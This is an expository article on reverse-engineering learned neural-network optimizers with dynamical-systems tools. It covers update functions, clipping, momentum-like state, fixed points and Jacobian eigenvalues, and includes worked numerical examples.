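# Reverse-engineering learned optimizers with dynamical-systems analysis

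## Learned optimizers and the parts of hand-designed ones

A learned optimizer is a neural network that computes how far and in which direction to move each of a model's parameters at each step of training. Normally a short formula does this, such as momentum or Adam, which engineers developed by thinking about how optimization goes wrong. Designers of a learned optimizer instead run it on many sample problems and adjust its weights until the results are good. The resulting rule is encoded in those weights, so nobody can read it like an equation.

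In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020; full version at NeurIPS 2021), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, then at Google, tried to recover the update rule from the weights. They analyzed four trained networks and found momentum, gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules and learning-rate adaptation. Judging that finding requires knowing what these techniques look like in hand-designed optimizers.

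### Gradient descent and its repairs

Training a model means finding values for its parameters, x, that make a loss f(x) small. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and a positive slope means that raising the parameter raises the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope, then repeats:

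x(k+1) = x(k) − α·g(k)

Here k counts the steps, and α, the learning rate, sets their size.

This rule can fail to converge even on a loss with one parameter. If the loss is ½λx², a bowl with curvature λ, the gradient is λx and each step multiplies x by (1 − αλ). The steps converge only if αλ is between 0 and 2; above 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. A real model has many curvatures but a single α, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate and progress along the flattest one is slow. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) derives the convergence rate for bowls of any dimension. With the best α, each step multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For κ = 100 the factor is about 0.98, and cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 345 steps.

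Momentum addresses this slow progress along the floor of a narrow valley. It adds a velocity v, a running sum of past gradients in which each older one counts for less:

v(k+1) = β·v(k) + g(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·v(k+1)

Gradients across the valley keep changing sign and largely cancel in the sum, while those along the floor agree and accumulate. Under a constant gradient g, the velocity grows to g/(1 − β), so with β = 0.9 the steps become ten times as long as those of gradient descent. Momentum is usually pictured as a heavy ball rolling downhill. In Goh's analysis, the best momentum settings replace κ by its square root in the convergence rate, which for κ = 100 gives a factor of about 0.82 per step. At that long-run rate, momentum needs about 35 steps where gradient descent needs 345.

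Gradient clipping deals with sudden, enormous gradients. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, met them in recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights again at every time step. The gradient of such a network contains a product of many matrices, one per time step, and the product can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The loss surface then has something like a cliff in it, and one ordinary step at the cliff can throw the parameters far out of the valley they were in. The remedy is to shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold c:

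if ‖g‖ ≥ c, replace g by (c/‖g‖)·g

Mikolov had earlier capped each entry of the gradient separately at ±c, and Pascanu and colleagues report that this behaves similarly in practice to limiting the length of the whole gradient vector. The entry-by-entry version is the relevant one for the learned optimizers described below, because a rule that receives only one parameter's gradient cannot compute that length.

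A learning-rate schedule replaces the constant α with a function of the step number:

x(k+1) = x(k) − α(k)·g(k)

A learning-rate schedule allows large steps early in training without leaving the parameters jittering at the end. They jitter because the gradients are noisy. Most training computes each gradient from a small random batch of the data, so it differs from the true slope. In their lecture slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky advise turning the rate down near the end of training. They warn against doing it too soon, because lowering the rate reduces the error quickly but slows learning afterwards. Some schedules also begin with a warm-up, during which the rate rises.

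The same slides are the original source for RMSProp, which gives each parameter its own step size. Gradients in different layers of a network can differ widely in magnitude, so no single learning rate suits all of them. RMSProp keeps a running average s of the squared gradient and divides by its square root:

s(k+1) = 0.9·s(k) + 0.1·g(k)²

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·g(k)/√s(k+1)

An older method, rprop, used only the sign of the gradient, which Hinton and colleagues show can fail on random batches. In their example, a weight receives a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The weight should stay roughly where it is, but a rule that uses only signs moves it nine steps one way and one step back. Dividing the gradient by a slowly changing average of its recent magnitude keeps successive steps in proportion to their gradients, so the ten steps roughly cancel.

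Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, combines a momentum-like average of the gradient with the scaling of RMSProp. It also corrects both averages for having started at zero:

m(k+1) = β₁·m(k) + (1 − β₁)·g(k)

s(k+1) = β₂·s(k) + (1 − β₂)·g(k)²

m̂ = m(k+1)/(1 − β₁^(k+1)) and ŝ = s(k+1)/(1 − β₂^(k+1))

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·m̂/(√ŝ + ε)

The step count k starts at 0, and the suggested settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. The corrections matter most at the start. On the first step the raw averages are 0.1·g and 0.001·g², and dividing the first by the square root of the second would give a step of about 3.2α; with the corrections the step is α. Adam is designed to make one step size work whatever the scale of the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves the update unchanged, and α roughly bounds the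 length of each parameter's step. Kingma and Ba also point out that near a minimum the gradients tend to disagree in sign, so m̂ becomes small relative to √ŝ and the steps shrink without any schedule. A falling step size found inside a network may therefore come from a schedule or from a mechanism like this one.

### One definition for both kinds of rule

Each of these rules carries some numbers forward from step to step (none for gradient descent, one per parameter for momentum) and turns them, with the new gradient, into a change in the parameter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write this as a general definition of an optimizer:

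h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

The vector h is the optimizer state, and the function F updates it when a gradient arrives. The change in x is a weighted sum of the entries of h, with fixed weights given by the readout w. F, w and the initial state fully specify an optimizer.

Momentum is a special case in which the state h is a single number, the velocity. With F(h, g) = βh + g and w = −α, the two lines above become the two momentum equations. RMSProp also fits, with two numbers in the state: the running average s, which has a readout weight of zero, and the scaled gradient g/√s, which has a weight of −α.

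A person chooses F in advance for a hand-designed optimizer, whereas in a learned optimizer F is a neural network, and training sets its weights together with w. The 2021 study uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The 2020 workshop version used 256 units, so each parameter has 256 numbers of state, compared with one for momentum. A GRU of that size has roughly 200,000 weights. Networks with 64 and 128 units showed similar mechanisms.

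The definition applies to each parameter separately. All parameters share the same network weights, but each has its own state, and the only input is that parameter's gradient. The network does not receive the step number, the loss or the parameter's layer, so any differences in its behaviour over time or between layers must come from the state and the sequence of gradients. Momentum, RMSProp and Adam also work parameter by parameter. The definition excludes methods that use relations between parameters, such as L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the whole loss surface.

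This recurrent, parameter-by-parameter design goes back to *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016), which used a two-layer LSTM, an older relative of the GRU, with 20 units in each layer. The paper traces the general idea from Bengio's 1990 work on simple trainable update rules to two 2001 papers, one by Hochreiter and co-authors and one by Younger and co-authors, in which one network learned to train another. The 2016 paper's contribution was largely to make the idea work at a larger scale. A network that handled all parameters jointly would need an enormous state, but one small network, copied across parameters, could train models with tens of thousands of parameters.

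### Meta-training

Training the optimizer itself goes by the name of meta-training. It has an inner loop, in which the optimizer works on some problem, and an outer loop, which improves the optimizer. One round of the outer loop goes like this:

1. Draw a problem from the task: a loss function and starting values for x.
2. Run the learned optimizer on it for a fixed number of steps, keeping the whole chain of computations. This is the unroll.
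3. Average the loss over all the steps of the run. The average is the meta-objective, the quantity that meta-training tries to make small.
4. Backpropagate through the run, that is, apply the chain rule backwards from the average loss through every step, to find how a small change in each weight of the optimizer would have changed the average.
5. Average these gradients over several runs and adjust the optimizer's weights accordingly.

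Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer on the sum of the losses at every step, although a user mostly cares about the final loss. They explain that if only the final loss counts, only the final step provides information for training the optimizer, which makes backpropagation inefficient. They also split runs of 100 steps into pieces of 20 for backpropagation. This saves computation but biases the result, because the optimizer gets no credit for an early update whose benefit comes after the piece ends.

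The 2021 study avoided that bias by backpropagating through complete runs. According to its appendix, each run lasted 200 steps, each outer step averaged over 32 runs, and meta-training took 5,000 outer steps. Training one optimizer therefore required 160,000 runs and 32 million inner steps, which took a few hours on a single TPU core because the problems were small. These figures come from an earlier stage of the work and apply only to the first three tasks. The appendix lists three tasks, all with noise-free gradients, while the finished paper includes a fourth with noisy gradients.

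In the outer loop, the authors trained the optimizer's weights with Adam, clipping each entry of the gradient at 5 and reducing the learning rate by a fifth every 500 steps. Clipping makes sense here because a learned optimizer is a recurrent network and a 200-step run is a long sequence, the setting in which Pascanu and colleagues found exploding gradients. But the clipping and schedule applied only to training the weights. They were not built into the rule that the optimizer applied to x, so any clipping or schedule that the authors later found in that rule had been learned during meta-training. More recent work has largely replaced backpropagation through long runs with evolution strategies, which perturb the optimizer's weights at random and compare the resulting losses, as Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*.

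### Four tasks and a race against tuned baselines

The authors meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. They wanted the tasks to have different loss surfaces. They also wanted them to converge in few steps, because each meta-training step requires complete optimization runs.

| Task | What the optimizer minimizes | Parameters | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | ½‖Ax − b‖² with random A and b, a convex bowl | 5 | exact |
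| Rosenbrock | (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a curved valley with one minimum | 2 | exact |
| Two moons | Classification error of a network with three hidden layers, on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents | 8,577 | exact |
| MNIST | Classification error of a four-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits | 82,250 | noisy, from batches of 100 images |

Theory covers linear regression best, because the curvature is the same everywhere. The Rosenbrock function is a standard and difficult test of optimizers. Starting points range from −2 to 2 in x and from −1 to 3 in y. The slope in the x direction is about −4,000 near the corner (−2, −1), but only −2 at the origin, which is on the valley floor. In the two-moons task, each new problem is the same network with a new set of initial weights.

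The baselines were momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each tuned separately on every task by picking the best of 2,500 random settings. The best setting was the one with the lowest average training loss, which was also the meta-objective for the learned optimizer. None of the winning settings lay at the edge of the range searched. The learned optimizer had the lowest average training loss on all four tasks, measured on 64 new test problems per task.

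On linear regression, though, the loss curves show momentum overtaking the learned optimizer late in the run and continuing to reduce the loss. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute this to the objective used to train the learned optimizer, which rewards early progress because the losses are largest then. With made-up numbers, for example, getting through the early phase ten steps sooner, at a loss of 10, takes 100 off the total loss, while finishing the last hundred steps at 0.00001 instead of 0.001 takes off less than 0.1. The learned optimizer does better on the measure its designers chose, but a user who wanted the most exact solution to a regression problem would still do well to pick momentum.

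The baselines also had fewer components. The appendix lists the tuned settings: the learning rate for all three rules, the momentum setting for momentum and Adam, and the averaging rate of the squared gradient for RMSProp and Adam. It lists no schedule or clipping threshold. A hand-designed rule with momentum, clipping, a schedule and adaptive scaling all tuned together might have closed some or all of the gap, but the comparison did not include one. The learned optimizer's win could therefore come from a well-tuned combination of known techniques or from something new.

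Maheswaranathan and colleagues ask of learned optimizers, "If they did learn a new optimization technique, how would we know?" The Adam paper gives a reason for each term, and later researchers could use those reasons to find flaws in the method and to study when it converges. A learned optimizer's performance gives them no such starting point. Looking directly at its updates had not helped much either. In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues plotted the steps their LSTM proposed and could see some kind of momentum, noisier than Adam's, but they called such plotting inherently difficult because every update depends on the whole run up to that point.

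The question matters in practice to anyone who has to check a learning algorithm that no person wrote. Hand-designed optimizers remain the usual choice, but by 2026 learned ones had reached language-model training. *Celo2* (2026) reports one that beats well-tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Good results on familiar problems are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The LSTM of 2016 outperformed every baseline on the network it had trained with, even when that network's width was doubled, but failed when the network's sigmoid activation function was replaced with ReLU, another common one. *Learning Gradient Descent* (Lv, Jiang and Li, 2017) describes a second failure, in which the optimizer worked well for 200 steps but the loss rose dramatically over much longer runs. The loss curve up to step 200 showed no sign of this. Predicting such a failure would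 require knowing how the rule turns gradients into steps.

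## The update function, and gradient clipping as its saturation

One way to see how an optimizer turns gradients into steps is to freeze its state, try many different gradients on it, and plot the step that each would produce. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the resulting curve the update function:

Δx = w·F(h, g), with h held fixed

The update function is easy to plot even when the state h has 256 entries, because with h fixed, the network maps a single number, the gradient, to another, the parameter change. The curve depends on h, so a researcher can plot it for states from a real run and compare the results.

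A single curve can describe the update only if the optimizer treats each parameter separately. *Celo2* divides the steps for a whole array of weights by their root-mean-square size, so the step for one weight also depends on the gradients of the other weights in the array.

The effective learning rate is the size of the curve's slope at zero gradient. For gradient descent, it equals α. It measures only the immediate response to a gradient, so it is also α for momentum, even though momentum's steps can grow much longer as the velocity builds up.

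### Four template curves

Each hand-designed technique gives the update function a recognizable shape. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used four of these shapes to interpret the learned optimizers.

| Rule | Update function | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −αg | A straight line through zero |
| Clipping at ±c | −αg, but never beyond ±αc | A line that goes flat at both ends |
| Momentum | −αg − αβv | The same line, higher or lower depending on the velocity v |
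| RMSProp | −αg/√(0.9s + 0.1g²) | A line whose slope near zero depends on the running average s |

Gradient descent has no state, so its update function is always the same line. Under momentum, a positive velocity shifts the line down, and the parameter keeps decreasing even when the new gradient is zero. Under RMSProp, a history of large gradients makes the middle of the curve shallower.

The exact RMSProp curve also flattens, so a single flat-ended curve could come from either clipping or adaptive scaling. RMSProp adds the new gradient to the average before dividing, so for very large gradients the 0.1g² term dominates and the step approaches 3.2α. Kingma and Ba give the same limit for Adam at its suggested settings when every earlier gradient was zero. Comparing curves from several states can distinguish the two mechanisms, because the RMSProp curve bends at a gradient of around 3√s, which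 increases as the average grows, whereas a clipping threshold is fixed.

### Clipping in the trained networks

The learned optimizers' update functions flatten at large gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the thresholds where this happens stay consistent across optimizer states, which fits gradient clipping better than RMSProp.

How much the optimizer clips depends on the gradients a task produces. In their appendix, Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot each curve at the optimizer's initial state and, below it, the distribution of gradient sizes. On linear regression, the curve is close to a straight line over the gradients the optimizer encountered, so it hardly clips. On Rosenbrock, the gradients extend much further into the flat part of the curve.

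They tentatively suggest that the shape of the Rosenbrock function is the reason. Clipping would let the optimizer use a large learning rate in the curved valley without diverging when a step lands on the steep ground outside it.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Take a rule with no momentum, a slope of 0.0015 and a largest step of 0.1, so that clipping begins at a gradient of about 67. The slope and largest step are of the same order as those in the appendix's plots for this task. At the origin, the gradient in x is −2, so the step is 0.003 and isn't clipped. At the corner (−2, −1), the gradient is about −4,000 in x and −1,000 in y. Without clipping, x jumps from −2 to 4, where its gradient is about +25,000. The next step takes x to about −33, where its gradient is about −15 million, and the run diverges. With clipping, x and y each move by at most 0.1 per step, and after 14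 steps the point is close to the valley floor, near (−0.62, 0.36). A smaller learning rate could also prevent the jump, but it would slow progress along the valley.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, proved a more general result of this kind. The standard theory assumes one upper limit on the curvature everywhere. They instead let the limit rise with the gradient:

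curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁·‖g‖

Zhang and colleagues had observed this pattern while training an LSTM language model. Under this condition, a fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest region the run might enter. If M is the largest gradient in that region, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to M. A clipped rule can use a learning rate suited to the gentle regions, and its bound on the number of steps does not depend on M. Clipping can therefore be arbitrarily faster from a bad enough starting point. The theorem does not apply directly to the learned optimizers, because Zhang and colleagues clip the length of the whole gradient vector rather than each entry.

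The Rosenbrock function only partly follows the pattern. At the corner (−2, −1), the gradient's length is about 4,100 and the largest curvature is about 5,300, compared with 2 and 200 at the origin. But the valley floor is also sharply curved further out. At (−1.7, 2.89), the gradient is only about 5, while the curvature is about 2,500. A learning rate of 0.0015 times this curvature is 3.8, well above the limit of 2 for stable steps, and a gradient of 5 is too small to trigger clipping. The steps would swing back and forth across the valley, growing larger until the gradient reached the clipping threshold. Clipping would then keep the run from diverging, but something else would have to damp the swings.

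### Would any GRU clip?

The networks may flatten large gradients simply because they are GRUs. At each step a GRU forms a candidate state c, whose entries a tanh function keeps between −1 and 1, and mixes it with the old state:

h(k+1) = z·h(k) + (1 − z)·c

The gate z is between 0 and 1 for each entry, so every new entry is a weighted average of the old one and the candidate. An entry that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range. Since the readout is linear, the step cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the readout weights, however large the gradient is. A GRU optimizer therefore has a maximum step size before any meta-training, so a curve that eventually flattens is not evidence that the optimizer learned anything.

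What meta-training can change is where the flattening starts. A one-unit version makes this clear:

Δx = −A·tanh(s·g)

The effective learning rate is A·s and the largest step is A. Doubling A and halving s keeps the learning rate the same but doubles both the largest step and the gradient at which the curve flattens. Training can therefore set the clipping threshold separately from the learning rate by adjusting the network's input and output weights.

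The four trained networks ended up with very different thresholds. The curve is nearly straight for gradients between −5 and 5 on linear regression, but on MNIST it flattens within ±0.01, a range 500 times narrower. The networks share the same architecture, so the difference must come from meta-training, which is good evidence that they adapted their thresholds to the task. The nearly straight curve on linear regression also shows that a GRU can avoid clipping where clipping has little use.

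It is weaker evidence that clipping itself improved the results. Any network has to adjust to the scale of its gradients to get a usable learning rate, and the threshold may partly result from that. Meta-training also included a small penalty on large optimizer weights, which discourages the large readout weights needed for a high maximum step. A direct test would replace the Rosenbrock optimizer's curve with a straight line of the same slope and count how many runs diverge. The calculation above suggests that many would, but it used a much simpler rule.

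More recent designs limit the step outside the network. The kind of learned optimizer that *Celo2* builds on used the network's raw output as the step. *Celo2* normalizes that output and lets the user choose the step size, and it credits the normalization with helping the rule carry over to much larger models.

### The curve that bends back

On MNIST, the step grows with the gradient up to a point and then shrinks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this consistently in optimizers they trained from different random seeds, and they write that its benefit, if any, "remains a mystery". The shrinking step is an exception to their general description of update functions as straight in the middle and flat at the extremes. They summarize each curve by its slope at zero because of that general description.

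When the curve bends back, a gradient of 20 can produce a shorter step than a gradient of 2, so the parameter slows down as the slope gets steeper. Clipping is different because it never gives a larger gradient a smaller step. If the threshold is 1, gradients of 2 and 20 both produce the step for 1, and a parameter on a steep slope moves at full speed. None of the four templates bends back. The exact formula for Adam does, very slightly, in some states. After a long run of gradients equal to 1, the step is longest for a new gradient of about 111 and falls by about 4% beyond that. But this comes from accumulated momentum, whereas the MNIST curve bends back at the initial state, before any gradient has arrived.

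Noise is one possible explanation, since MNIST is the only one of the four tasks with noisy gradients. If a few batches produce very wrong gradients, a very large gradient is more likely to be an error than a steep slope. Suppose that true slopes have a standard deviation of 1, that ordinary noise has the same spread, that the noise is ten times as large in 1% of batches, and that all three follow bell curves. The best estimate of the true slope is then about 1.5 after a gradient of 3, but only about 0.3 after a gradient of 6. An optimizer that had learned this would make smaller updates as gradients became very large. Statisticians use curves of this shape, called redescending, to keep outliers from distorting an average.

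Gradient noise of this kind occurs in deep learning. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) cites several studies that found large errors to be much more common than a normal distribution predicts. *Why Clipping Matters in AdaGrad?* (Mazumder, Mohd and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such errors affect AdaGrad, a relative of RMSProp that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Rare large errors inflate that sum and distort the direction of later steps, and clipping fixes this. In both papers, though, the remedy is ordinary clipping, which an update function that levels off would provide. The damage to AdaGrad also happens in the optimizer's state, whereas the update function shows only how a large error changes the parameter on the same step.

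Discounting large gradients can also do harm by biasing the updates. In the example from Hinton and colleagues' slides, nine gradients of +0.1 and one of −0.9 should cancel. Clipped at 0.3, they add up to +0.6, and a curve that bends back could give the one large gradient even less weight. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, note that in standard analyses this bias keeps clipped training from reaching the optimum. They prove that the bias disappears with large enough batches if the noise shrinks along with the true gradient, as it can in a model large enough to fit its data perfectly. Whether the bend helps on MNIST would therefore depend on the kind of noise that batches of 100 images produce. Repeating the meta-training with exact gradients would show whether the bend develops without noise.

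The curve could also bend because the optimizer uses gradient size to infer what kind of parameter it is updating. On MNIST, biases (the constant offsets added in each layer) have larger gradients than other parameters, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the learned optimizer gives them lower learning rates. At the first step, the optimizer can only infer a parameter's type from the size of its gradient. As a made-up example, suppose a typical weight has a gradient of 0.002 and needs a learning rate of 2, while a typical bias has a gradient of 0.008 and needs a learning rate of 0.25. Their steps are 0.004 and 0.002, so a single curve through both points has to bend back down. However, the two-moons network also has biases, and its curve flattens without bending back, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

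Alternatively, the bend may do nothing useful. In a GRU, the gradient feeds both the candidate c and the gate z, and the new state includes the product (1 − z)·c. As the gradient grows, c can rise towards 1 while 1 − z falls towards 0, so the product rises and then falls. If few gradients are large enough to pass the peak, meta-training would do little to correct the shape. The bend's recurrence across seeds does not rule this out, because every seed shared the same architecture and task. To test this, one could flatten the curve beyond its peak, leave the rest of the optimizer unchanged, and check whether the training loss on new MNIST problems gets worse.

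## Fixed points and linear approximation of the optimizer's state

An update function describes one step with the optimizer's state held constant. In a real run, each gradient also changes the state, so a different update function applies to the next gradient. Explaining a learned optimizer therefore requires describing how its state changes, which nobody can see by plotting the state's 256 numbers per parameter one by one.

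Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a method from the theory of dynamical systems, which are systems whose next state follows from the present one by a fixed rule. The method is to look for fixed points, where the system's state stays the same, and then approximate the motion around them with a linear rule, which is easy to solve. David Sussillo, a co-author of the 2021 study, had developed this method for recurrent networks with Omri Barak. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), published in *Neural Computation* in 2013, describes the search and reports tests on three small tasks.

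### The search

A fixed point is a state h* that the optimizer leaves unchanged while the gradient keeps a constant value g*:

F(h*, g*) = h*

For momentum, the fixed point under a constant gradient g is the velocity g/(1 − β). A GRU has no such formula, so the search is numerical:

1. Choose the constant input g*. Zero is the natural first choice, because exact gradients shrink as training converges.
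2. Pick a starting state h, usually one that the network visited in a real run.
3. Leave the network's weights alone and adjust h to minimize q(h) = ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖².
4. Keep the result if q is below a small threshold.
5. Repeat from many starting states and merge results that coincide.
6. At each remaining point, compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues.

The quantity q is half the squared distance the state would move in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak compare it to kinetic energy.

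A simpler method, running the network under a constant input until it stops, would find only attractors, the fixed points to which nearby states converge. It would miss saddles, which pull states in along some directions and push them away along others. Saddles can be important to the computation, as they were in a network of 1,000 units that Sussillo and Barak trained to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels, which makes eight possible memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check whether the network used the saddles, they gave it pulses of increasing strength. The state passed closer to a saddle as the pulses grew stronger, until one was strong enough to carry it over to a different memory.

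The search also finds slow points, where the state still moves, but very little. Over a short run, a slow point can function like a fixed point. Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks, which had to average the last two pulses it received, stored the two values as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Only two points on the sheet were fixed. Sussillo and Barak simulated 1,000 seconds to map the drift along the sheet, whereas a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

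A line of fixed points can store a single value because the state can rest anywhere along it. AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients is a simple example, since it stays constant when the gradient is zero. If such a line also attracts nearby states, it is a line attractor.

Researchers choose how slowly a state must move to count as fixed. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which uses the same search, accepts a point when the squared movement is below 10⁻¹⁰. Others have used a threshold of 10⁻⁸ for the average squared movement per unit. The state may therefore still move slowly along a line of "approximate fixed points".

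### From the Jacobian to a memory length

Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the motion of the state:

h(k+1) − h* ≈ J·(h(k) − h*) + b·(g(k) − g*)

The Jacobian J is a square matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the next value of the i-th number in the state changes with the current value of the j-th. The i-th entry of the vector b is the rate at which that next value changes with the gradient. A network with 256 units has a 256-by-256 Jacobian at each fixed point.

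The eigenvectors of J split this motion into independent parts, the eigenmodes. Each step multiplies a displacement from h* along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, so after n steps the displacement has been multiplied by λⁿ. It shrinks if the magnitude of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the displacement rotate as it shrinks or grows.

An eigenvalue thus translates into a memory length:

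steps to halve = ln 2 / |ln|λ||

An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the displacement in one step, 0.9 in about 6.6 steps, and 0.99 in about 69 steps, or about a third of a 200-step run. Along a line of fixed points, the eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the displacement never fades. For momentum, the Jacobian J is the number β, so we can compare a learned optimizer's eigenvalues directly with momentum settings.

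### A one-unit optimizer

The whole procedure fits on a page for an optimizer with a single number of state:

h' = tanh(0.9h + g)

Δx = −0.1h'

Here h' is the next state. Without the tanh, this would be momentum with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

When the gradient is zero, the only fixed point of h = tanh(0.9h) is h* = 0. The derivative of tanh(u) is 1 − tanh²(u), so the Jacobian at a fixed point is 0.9(1 − h*²), which equals 0.9 at h* = 0. The optimizer therefore behaves like momentum near zero.

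With the gradient held at 0.5, the fixed point moves to about 0.853, since tanh(0.9 × 0.853 + 0.5) ≈ 0.853. The eigenvalue falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.853²), or about 0.245. Starting from zero, the state comes within 0.01 of the new fixed point in four steps.

At that state, a gradient of zero gives a step of −0.1·tanh(0.9 × 0.853), or about −0.065. The update function's slope there has magnitude 0.1 × (1 − 0.646²), or about 0.058.

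| | Gradient held at 0 | Gradient held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 0.853 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.9 | 0.245 |
| Steps to halve a small displacement | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Step for a zero gradient, from that state | 0 | −0.065 |
| Effective learning rate at that state | 0.1 | 0.058 |

The curve has moved down, as it does under momentum, and its slope has fallen, as under RMSProp. It also flattens at both ends, as under clipping. A single tanh produces all three effects, although a researcher could list them as three mechanisms in this optimizer.

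Changing the weight 0.9 produces other kinds of fixed point. At 1.1, zero becomes unstable and two attractors appear at about ±0.503. An optimizer whose state is at either attractor would keep moving its parameter by 0.05 per step even with no gradient. At exactly 1, zero is again the only fixed point, but nearby states approach it very slowly. The squared movement of a state at 0.06 would fall below a threshold of 10⁻⁸, and 200 steps later the state would still be about 0.049.

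### A line attractor in sentiment networks

Before the work on optimizers, the method's best-known success was with networks that classify text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to read reviews one word at a time and classify them as positive or negative. The activity of individual units looked unintelligible.

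For each architecture, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a line. In the LSTM that the paper examines most closely, the slowest eigenmode at these points had a time constant (the time for a displacement to fall to 37% of its initial size) of around 1,000 words, compared with around 100 for the next two. The average review in that LSTM's dataset had about 175 words. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network was keeping a running balance of positive and negative words. Nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset gave the same result. For a task with N categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the corresponding structure as a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four.

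The same paper found that the linear approximation, when restarted from the true state at every word, predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. The line attractor explained the network's behavior well, but when the linearized LSTM ran on its own predictions, its errors accumulated and it classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so accumulated error probably caused the linearized LSTM's poor performance, not a lack of expressive power.

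### What linearization guarantees

The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports the method near hyperbolic fixed points, which are those where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude 1. In some region around such a point, the true system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, but the theorem does not give the size of that region.

In the one-unit optimizer, linearization at zero is accurate for small states but not for large ones. Starting from 0.1 with no gradient, the linear rule predicts 0.0590 after five steps, and the true value is 0.0585. Starting from 0.853, it predicts 0.504, but the true value is 0.326. The larger state halves in under four steps, although the eigenvalue implies 6.6. A learned optimizer's initial state may also be far from any fixed point, in which case the eigenvalues at the fixed point it eventually reaches poorly predict its first steps.

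The theorem also does not cover lines of fixed points, because motion along the line has an eigenvalue of 1. With the weight set to 1, the linear rule for the one-unit optimizer predicts that a state of 0.1 never changes, but it actually falls to about 0.077 in 100 steps. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this gap in the theory but report that it has rarely caused problems in practice.

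Researchers can check the linear approximation by comparing its linear term with the next, quadratic term. Sussillo and Barak did this for a network trained to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, whose state circled far from the fixed points. The linear term was at least twice as large along every trajectory, and the eigenvalues closely predicted the frequencies. The same comparison along the real runs of a learned optimizer would show where its eigenvalues can be trusted.

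### Gradients that never settle

Each fixed point is computed for a constant gradient, but an optimizer in use rarely receives one. Suppose the gradient in the one-unit example alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, as it might when steps bounce across a narrow valley. The state then alternates between about 0.26 and −0.26, far from the fixed points at ±0.853, and the effective learning rate stays at about 0.095 instead of falling to 0.058. RMSProp's effective learning rate would be the same for the constant and alternating gradients, because it squares the gradient. A map of fixed points for different gradients therefore shows where the state is heading at each step, which can be far from its current value.

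Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, studied this problem in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that spends 50 internal steps on each image while its attention moves around. At each step, Hannagan froze everything except the network's state, found the fixed point, and then let the network continue. The fixed point moved at every step, and the state followed one step behind. On average, the state was at a distance of 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

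The state could follow the fixed point so closely because the eigenvalues were small. The largest had a median magnitude of 0.15, so a single step covered most of the distance to the fixed point. An optimizer with an eigenvalue of 0.9 would cover only a tenth of that distance per step and trail much further behind.

Hannagan also found that untrained versions of the network had attracting fixed points, so the attraction came from the architecture. The same is true of a GRU with small random weights and no biases. Its update gate keeps about half of the old state at each step, which gives an attractor at zero with eigenvalues near 0.5. Convergence to a fixed point is therefore weak evidence that a learned optimizer has learned anything. An eigenvalue that meta-training has moved from 0.5 to 0.9 is much better evidence.

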